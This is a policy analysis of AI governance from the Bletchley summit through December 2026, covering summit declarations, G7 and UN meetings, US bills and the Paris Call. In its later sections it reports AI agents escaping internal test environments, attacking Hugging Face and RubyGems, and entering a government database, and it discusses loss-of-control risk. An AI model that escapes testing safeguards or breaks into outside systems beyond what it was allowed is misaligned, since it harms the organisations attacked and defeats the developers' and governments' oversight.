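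Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In the draft, Anthropic asked for binding rules on catastrophic risk, including loss of control, but set a high bar for using them against a company like itself.

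### Federal action in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before releasing them to other partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement. It selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, whereas Biden's reporting duty also covered biological weapons and self-copying. The Congressional Research Service describes this as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, towards security against outside threats. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. Although participation was voluntary, ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

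By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
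| MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Requires government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest on loss of control. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to keep a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In practice, the Center could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. The signatories of the Asilomar principles had asked in 2017 for strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and no government had made such controls binding since. Most of the draft's measures would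 take 18 months to start, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would come almost at once.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan revised it to make the federal rules a minimum. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, and the SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy.

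The sponsors say little about summits in their own explanations. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff writes that many of the companies and their workers are in California, his state, and that he has "been hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years". He also calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions so far. His account is direct testimony that warnings about catastrophe reached a legislator, but he heard them from constituents and companies at home, as well as from researchers.

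### Japan's law without penalties

Japan led the G7 when the group wrote the Hiroshima code, but its parliament chose not to make the code binding. The AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, mostly creates duties for the government. Ministers must adopt a national plan for AI, and the prime minister leads a new headquarters that coordinates policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies responsible. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no fine for refusing.

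Japan's act requires the government to write guidelines consistent with international norms, and Japan had already built the Hiroshima code into its voluntary guidelines for businesses in 2024. This requirement resembles Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, but the European code helps developers meet a binding duty, while Japan's guidelines are not tied to any such duty.

This was a deliberate policy. Japanese officials wanted companies to invest in AI, thought existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright already covered many harms, and had promoted the Hiroshima code abroad as an alternative to strict regulation. Keeping the code voluntary at home is consistent with that. Large Japanese companies have been among its most reliable participants.

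### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament went further and passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators had been considering AI bills since well before the summit, and the act merged 19 of them. The summit therefore cannot explain why the country has an AI law, but it could have affected the section on the most powerful models.

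Most of the act concerns more immediate risks. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible and keep a person in charge of it. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic deepfakes. South Korea's rules on hiring and lending software took effect almost two years before the EU's are due to.

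The section on powerful models applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's order, if they also meet other conditions set by the government. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. This roughly turns the first and third Seoul clauses into legal duties. But developers do not have to set thresholds in advance, publish a safety framework or promise to stop, and the act does not name weapons or loss of control. South Korea co-hosted the summit where companies made those promises, but it has made fewer of them binding than California has.

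Enforcement is also light. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

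## The summits turn to growth, February 2025 to February 2026

France, Canada and India hosted the next big meetings between February 2025 and February 2026. All three wanted to talk mainly about using AI and spreading its benefits, and they gave less attention to the risks in the 2023 and 2024 texts. Meanwhile, legislators in Brussels, California and South Korea were turning parts of those texts into law.

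### Paris, February 2025

The French government called its summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than risk management. Before the summit, Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, had said there was no evidence of AI systems escaping human control. Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her telling the opening session that it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application".

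Far more people took part in the AI Action Summit than at Bletchley, and they came from over 100 countries. The organisers said in the summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that they had involved more than 700 people in five working groups. The group on governance had members from 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Companies therefore had a much smaller share of the places in that group than on Bletchley's guest list.

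The programme left little room for the Bletchley agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants had to present security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers put the discussion of Bengio's scientific assessment in a back room. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks by this summit. Several had published nothing, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the programme included no follow-up.

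Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well, so they had not taken the place of catastrophic ones. In *AI Summit* (2025), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 criticised a flurry of investment announcements and a shift towards deregulation. Macron had announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen had announced a €200 billion European fund.

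Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the AI Action Summit (2025) statement. The word "risks" appears in it once, about AI's risks to "information integrity", a term that covers disinformation. The signatories also raised market concentration, energy use and the effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, bias or privacy.

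The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The US vice president, JD Vance, said in a speech that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The British government gave almost the opposite reason, telling the BBC that it agreed with much of the statement but that the text was unclear on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States. Four other countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the Paris list, which does not show whether they refused or did not take part.

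The Times reported during the summit that the Americans had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections. The signatories kept the environment and the United Nations but left out existential risk, which the French organisers had shown no wish to discuss. American pressure may therefore have changed little in the text.

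### Kananaskis, June 2025

The G7 leaders met four months later at Kananaskis in Alberta. Canada, the host, wanted to speed up the use of AI in government and small businesses, and its Prime Minister announced up to $185.6 million for adopting and commercialising it. All the members agreed to the leaders' statement on "AI for Prosperity", including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

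Kraus (2025) pointed out in the Lawfare article *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7 leaders did not use the word "safety" or mention AI-powered biological threats or deepfake fraud. This is true of the full text that the G7 (2025) published, including its annex. "Safe" appears once, in the title of an earlier plan, and "risks" appears once, about developing countries' fear of "disruption and exclusion". The leaders' other worries included pressure on power grids and job security in the creative industries.

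The G7's 2023 code of conduct covered biological weapons and disinformation, but the leaders dropped both subjects in 2025. Fraud was never among the code's seven risks. The leaders did not withdraw the code, and they promised to publicise its reporting framework under a heading about unlocking "AI opportunity through trust-building". Governments had written the code to make developers manage dangers, but were now using it to reassure small firms that might buy AI.

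Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 24 commitments on AI that G7 leaders made at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018, and classes 21 of them as dealing with risks. At Kananaskis, the count was 8 of 47. The 2018 figure looks too high, because several of those commitments were about training workers or involving women in developing AI, and Kirton must have counted some of these as dealing with risks. Still, the drop is too large for this to explain it.

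Kirton also argues that G7 promises on AI matter because governments keep them, citing an average compliance score of 92%. That average covers only four commitments, one of which was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". Kirton wrote the paper for a round table that Amazon's cloud business helped organise.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first developing country to host a summit, and it wanted to spread access to AI. It opened the event to the public, and 300,000 people came, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The report describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Nadesalingam's opinion piece *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* estimates that about 150 academics attended, compared with many hundreds of people from industry.

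The Indian government made more room for civil society groups than earlier hosts had, with working groups and sessions in the main programme. But *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan et al., 2026) found that these discussions had little connection to the decisions. Civil society participants could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company chiefs.

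A draft of the declaration supports this criticism. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper for EU governments, is dated 10 February, eight days before the dates on the declaration. Apart from small language corrections, it matches the final text, so nothing the 300,000 visitors said or that happened at the company stands could have affected the wording.

The United States, Britain, China, Russia, the EU and the other G7 members all endorsed the declaration. Counts of signatories vary. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gave 86, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations, so a few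 probably joined late. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the embassy's list.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, as Anda Bologa pointed out in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. "Safe" does not appear either, but "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories came closest to naming a danger when they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. They did not mention weapons, loss of control, bias, privacy, disinformation or human rights.

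### Counting words in the four declarations

The table shows how often three words appear in the main text of each summit declaration, excluding titles and lists of signatories. "Risk", "risks" and "risk-based" count as one word.

| Declaration | "Safety" | "Safe" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
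| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decline was less steady than the table suggests. The Bletchley text is more than one and a half times as long as the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), so relative to length, "safety" appears about as often in both. "Risk" appears much less often in the Seoul text, because the leaders there praised safety as a goal without describing many dangers. Both words are rare in the Paris text, although it is longer than Seoul's, and one of its four uses of "safety" is in the name of the Bletchley meeting.

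Counts like these measure emphasis and can mislead about substance. The British and American governments now prefer "security" to "safety", but they may still mean tests for dangerous capabilities. Brookings takes the New Delhi signatories' call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as a sign that safety remained a concern. Counts also don't distinguish warnings about catastrophe from warnings about deepfakes.

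A count also doesn't measure what governments do at home. Von der Leyen agreed to the Kananaskis statement in June 2025, and three weeks later experts appointed by the Commission delivered the Code of Practice, under which developers must test for loss of control. European rules on catastrophic risk became more specific as the declarations stopped mentioning it.

### Why the hosts changed the subject

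The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host can choose a new subject, and the three hosts may have had different reasons for avoiding safety. Hickok and colleagues see the lack of a secretariat as a weakness, because nobody checks whether companies or governments have kept the promises they made at the last meeting.

**Company influence.** There is no good evidence that exhibitors or sponsors shaped the summit declarations, although companies were conspicuous in New Delhi and a summit that attracts investors is unlikely to list the dangers of companies' products. The New Delhi draft was ready before the exhibition opened. Kraus makes a stronger case that companies had influence through national politics. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it opposed binding rules for them. In between, the French developer Mistral raised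 €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former minister under Macron, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral".

**The change of US government** best explains Kananaskis. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has said that the G7's 2023 code was "built heavily upon" the companies' pledges to the White House (quoted by Kraus). His statement is direct testimony from an American official, which the matching wording alone could not provide. If Washington brought the risks of weapons and self-copying models into the G7, it makes sense that those risks dropped out once a US government opposed to such codes took office. But France had planned its summit before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that innovation had already joined the agenda in Seoul, when Biden was president. Trump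 was also president in 2018, when the G7 leaders at Charlevoix asked industry to address bias and misuse.

In January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. This made governments more anxious to move quickly. But competition with China did not prevent agreement on safety in 2023, when the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration even though the Biden administration was already restricting chip exports to China.

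**Europe's worry about growth.** Bologa puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power below 5%. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* describes Europe as "eager to ride the rising tide". Macron told French newspapers that "we should not be afraid of innovation" (Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025)), but he also argued at the summit that AI needed rules to move forward. He wanted investment and did not think the EU had to drop its rules, which fits a summit text with little on risks but some reference to human rights.

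**Poorer countries' wish for access.** Brookings reports that much of the world wants a share of AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation, or systems that do not suit local needs. This explains why the New Delhi signatories included items such as a charter on spreading access to AI resources, but not why they left out catastrophic harm. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the Bletchley declaration, which covered both catastrophic harm and the digital divide.

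The omissions in New Delhi probably have more to do with getting every major power to sign. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the United States "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI. Washington could sign the text without contradicting that position because it consisted of voluntary initiatives and did not mention risk.

### The case for the change

Some commentators welcomed the new direction. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, saw an opportunity to permanently "marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI". An article on the website of eTrade for all, a trade partnership led by the United Nations, called the Paris summit a success that rebalanced the debate about which risks matter. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading benefits.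 In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation.

The argument about access is the most persuasive. A country with few doctors or teachers can lose more by going without AI than by using a faulty system. A small group of rich governments and companies had set the Bletchley agenda without asking many of these countries what they needed.

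The claim that hosts rebalanced attention from speculative dangers to real ones is harder to accept, because the later texts cover discrimination, surveillance and fraud less than the earlier ones did. A pledge to limit another present harm, the use of AI to deceive voters, also lapsed. Leading AI companies had made it at the Munich Security Conference in 2024. Kraus reports that it expired at the end of that year and that the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. The dismissal of loss of control as science fiction has also become harder to defend, since an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment 17 months after the Paris summit.

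Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wants governments to take catastrophic risk seriously, advised against trying to put it back on the summit agenda. He thought a summit covering growth, inclusion, present harms and extreme risks would produce weak results on all of them. He preferred separate talks, limited to security, among the countries with the most advanced AI. The United States might accept these more easily because they would not require broad regulation. But countries without advanced AI would have little say over dangers that could affect them too.

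### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, between the Kananaskis and New Delhi meetings, campaigners tried to bring firm limits back onto the international agenda. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Three non-profit organisations convened it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the United Nations General Assembly.

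More than 200 prominent people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 70 organisations supported it. Some signatories, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, worked for leading developers. The signatories wanted the limits to build on companies' existing voluntary commitments and to hold every advanced developer to the same thresholds. Shared thresholds would have addressed the main weakness of the Seoul promises, which let each company set its own.

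The organisers left the list to governments but suggested examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, systems that impersonate people, and models that copy themselves without permission. These examples covered concerns from both sides of the argument over risk. In 2019, industry members had persuaded the EU's expert group to delete the same term, "red lines".

Five months later, the governments in New Delhi made no such agreement. Kratsios had ruled out a binding agreement with enforcement for the United States, home to most of the leading developers. The EU's bans on practices such as social scoring amount to red lines, but they predate the call and apply only in the EU. As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the international agreement the signatories had asked for.

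## Company chiefs at the G7 and the return of safety, June to December 2026

Governments left the word "risk" out of the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. In November, some of the same governments and company chiefs signed a declaration that named misalignment and loss of control. In the nine months between, Anthropic built a model it would not release to the public, the United States cut its allies off from some American AI, and AI agents broke into computers outside their test environments.

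### Two shocks before the summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. An opinion piece in UN Today complained that a private company had made this choice with "no government mandate" and no international oversight.

On 12 June, three days before the G7 summit opened in Evian, France, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models. The order was meant to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to a Reuters story that techpartner.news published as *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Anthropic complied by shutting the models down worldwide without advance notice (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026),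 so Americans lost access too. The models became available again on 1 July.

Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, calls these events "two shocks" that forced every G7 leader to reconsider AI regulation. Governments feared that an attacker might use a model like Mythos and that Washington could switch off tools their own companies relied on. Neither event involved an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, which helps to explain what the leaders discussed at Evian.

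### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June, the last day of the summit, the leaders had a working lunch with about a dozen AI executives. Kirton counts it as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and business leaders during a summit, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. *The G7's Flexible Reset* (Mahli, 2026) names eleven of the guests. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, along with executives from Salesforce and from smaller developers in Canada, Germany, Britain, Japan and India. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) also includes the African Development Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, but no civil society group.

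Altman asked for "an international forum for discussion that establishes globally accepted standards for testing", which would also analyse risks impartially and give countries a place to cooperate. He told the leaders that society as a whole should shape the technology's future, not just the companies with the most capable systems. According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), Amodei and Hassabis called in a closed session for a narrower coalition led by the United States. Amodei proposed controlled access to frontier models for allies, chip trade limits that would exclude China, and cooperation on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

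Amodei's proposals suited his company. Controlled access for allies would have reopened foreign markets that Washington had closed five days earlier, and limits on chips hold back Chinese competitors. But someone worried about AI-aided weapons might sincerely recommend the same measures, so the company's interest doesn't settle whether they were good advice. It is more telling that neither Capacity's nor Mahli's account of the lunch mentions loss of control. The emphasis at Evian was on weapons, hackers and China, even though Anthropic had recently warned that models able to train their successors might escape human control. The company had also said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, as Gizmodo reported.

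The European leaders wanted access to the leading American models. President Emmanuel Macron planned to press for it, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). He said it was a "good thing" that US officials had recognised the models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist". The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which chosen countries or companies could use the restricted models to strengthen their cyberdefences.

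The G7 leaders agreed on one paragraph about AI in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), but not on a joint declaration on AI, as DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported. In the paragraph, they asked finance ministers and central banks to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including for the financial sector and labour markets, and asked their cyber experts to share information "as appropriate". The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in a recommendation about "social safety nets".

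The leaders went into more detail about a present harm in a separate text on protecting children online. It covered conversational AI and, according to Mahli, measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Bitter also quotes a unanimous agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That phrase is not in the growth statement and may come from the text on children.

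### What the G7's compliance scores measure

Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, is more optimistic about what such meetings achieve. He reports that G7 members have complied with 74% of their commitments on AI and quantum computing, and with 91% of the AI, quantum and digital commitments they made at Kananaskis in 2025. The United States scored 76% and 84% respectively.

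These percentages are rescaled average scores, not the share of commitments kept. The group's analysts choose some of a summit's commitments and score each member on each one: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They average the scores, add 1 and divide by 2 to get a percentage. An average of +0.48 becomes 74%, and +0.82 becomes 91%. A government that started work on every commitment and finished none would score 50%.

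Compliance here means that a government took the kind of action it had promised, usually before the next summit, whether or not anyone became safer. Even by Kirton's count, few of the Kananaskis commitments dealt with risks, so the score of 91% mainly shows that governments promoted AI as they had promised.

### Geneva and a summer of escapes

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with about 4,000 delegates. Every country could take part, and the agenda was much broader than Evian's. Secretary-General António Guterres gave first priority to child safety and second priority to human rights, including discrimination. He proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system accessible to children before releasing it. Johnson reports in *From AI to 'killer robots'* that Guterres also raised access for poorer countries and data centres'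 electricity use. At the opening, Guterres called "killer robots" his chief concern.

A panel of 40 scientists, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had just reported to the UN that AI might do catastrophic damage, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel also found that without standardised outside testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", according to The Stack. Companies did not control the meeting's agenda, and delegates heard about both catastrophic risks and present harms. The broad agenda made action harder, and the meeting led only to further talks, with a second dialogue planned for New York in May 2027.

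Within weeks, the scientists' phrase "on its own" stopped sounding speculative. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, whose investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached outside systems during similar tests. The Next Web's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports all of this. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics.

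On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. By 14 September, Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) had linked such appeals to fears of "a rogue takeover". In November Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

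### The Call for Control and the Security Council

The leaders of Norway and Finland made the first intergovernmental response when they published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited other heads of government by text message. Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Støre and his allies told the reporters they thought the United States was reluctant to deal with the risks.

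The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, who represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Another country had joined by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Among the G7 countries, only Canada and Germany signed at first. The signatories asked for three things:

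- companies should accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks
- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds

This went well beyond any earlier summit text. At Bletchley, governments had only encouraged developers to be open, and in Seoul, companies had explained how, "if at all", outsiders would help to judge risks. Here, heads of government called for mandatory testing but did not impose it, and the leaders of the countries where most frontier developers are based had not signed.

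Two days later France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened a meeting on AI. Britain and the United States had held the Council's first two formal meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France's meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The Council heard from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked.

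The company chiefs spoke about loss of control much more directly at the Council than they had at the Evian lunch, judging by reports of the lunch. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the Council (Borenstein and Peltz, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. This is stricter than the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold the company itself had chosen, because a company would need the evidence before it began. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways to verify what a country's models can do, and common standards on testing for misuse and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of the proposals.

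Bengio agreed about the danger but disagreed about who was responsible. He told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected the argument that competition forces them to continue: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." This is a fair challenge to anyone who asks governments for rules while training the next model. The usual answer, that a company that stops alone only gives up its lead to less careful competitors, may hold for a long pause, but it doesn't explain why companies could not have contained their own test agents.

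The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". But the White House's Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a technological "clique" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Anyone can download and run these models, and their developers cannot recall them.

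The Security Council was unlikely to make a binding decision, since the United States and China both have a veto. At the General Assembly, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier (de Mooij (2026), in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). De Mooij also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, which resembles the separate security talks that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended after the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in 2023, welcomed the leaders' statements but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

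### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, including heads of government, company chiefs and researchers, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Many joined by video. The meeting was therefore a multistakeholder forum hosted by a state. The Paris Call cites the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control as groundwork, but leaves out the Bletchley summit, the New Delhi summit and Macron's own AI Action Summit of 2025.

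In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories, who include company chiefs, promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They add "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This wording is plainer than the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control" and matches how researchers describe the problem.

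In their most specific promise, developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the operations of any model "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the July escape happened in an internal test before any release, a stage at which it is unclear whether the EU's rules apply. However, the developers do not promise to use these mechanisms, and the signatories set no level of danger at which a company must stop. The Seoul signatories had at least required each company to set its own. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and presumably a copy that has escaped.

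The promise on outside testing is weaker still. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that thinks a test inappropriate can decline it, and one that already allows no outside tests can cite that as its existing practice. Seven weeks earlier Altman had told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence of safety, a much stricter standard than the one in the text OpenAI signed. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in countries that have no such standards.

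The two published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government, which signed, lists nine countries and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies.

| | On both lists | Only on the Dutch list | Only on Stanciuc's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | None |
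| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | None | Sakana AI |

The Dutch list is the better guide to which countries signed, because a government that signed is unlikely to name three others by mistake. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, may have joined after the Dutch government drew up its list, which would bring the total to nine countries and ten companies.

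The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China. Google and Meta did not sign either, although Hassabis and Wang had both been at the Evian lunch. Amazon and xAI are not listed as signatories or as lunch guests. Most of the frontier developers that did sign had leaders who had been asking for rules.

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which had helped to convene the call for red lines, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk and creates no body to check compliance. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments have the same weakness. The Paris Call improves on them mainly by covering internal use and asking governments to give whistleblowers safe channels for reporting concerns.

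### Whether the forums led

The order of events suggests that governments were responding to incidents. The leaders at Evian discussed access and hacking, the problems that Mythos and the American order had raised. Loss of control reached heads of government as a group only after the July escape, and the signatories of the Call for Control gave the reason: "Recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards". On 14 September, as concern about the most advanced systems grew, a French diplomatic source announced plans for the Security Council meeting, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). Sponsors of the AI bills in Congress also cited the escaped models.

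The UN's scientists are a partial exception. They started work in February and, before the Hugging Face attack, warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm on its own. Their warning does not seem to have moved governments by itself, but it gave ministers an expert account of the problem when they wanted one. Earlier forums helped in a similar way. The Paris Call built on Hiroshima and Seoul, and much of it repeats what companies had promised there.

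In public, company chiefs pushed catastrophic risk up the agenda, and they did so more insistently in 2026 than in 2023. Their influence on the texts is harder to establish. The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call suits developers, but governments seeking as many signatures as possible also had a reason to accept or even suggest it. The firmest public opposition to global rules came from the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Axios that Amodei's November plan was "regulatory capture". Stigler's theory of capture may explain why a large firm would support some of that plan, but it explains support for the compulsory wait between models less well, because the companies with the strongest models would have to wait first.

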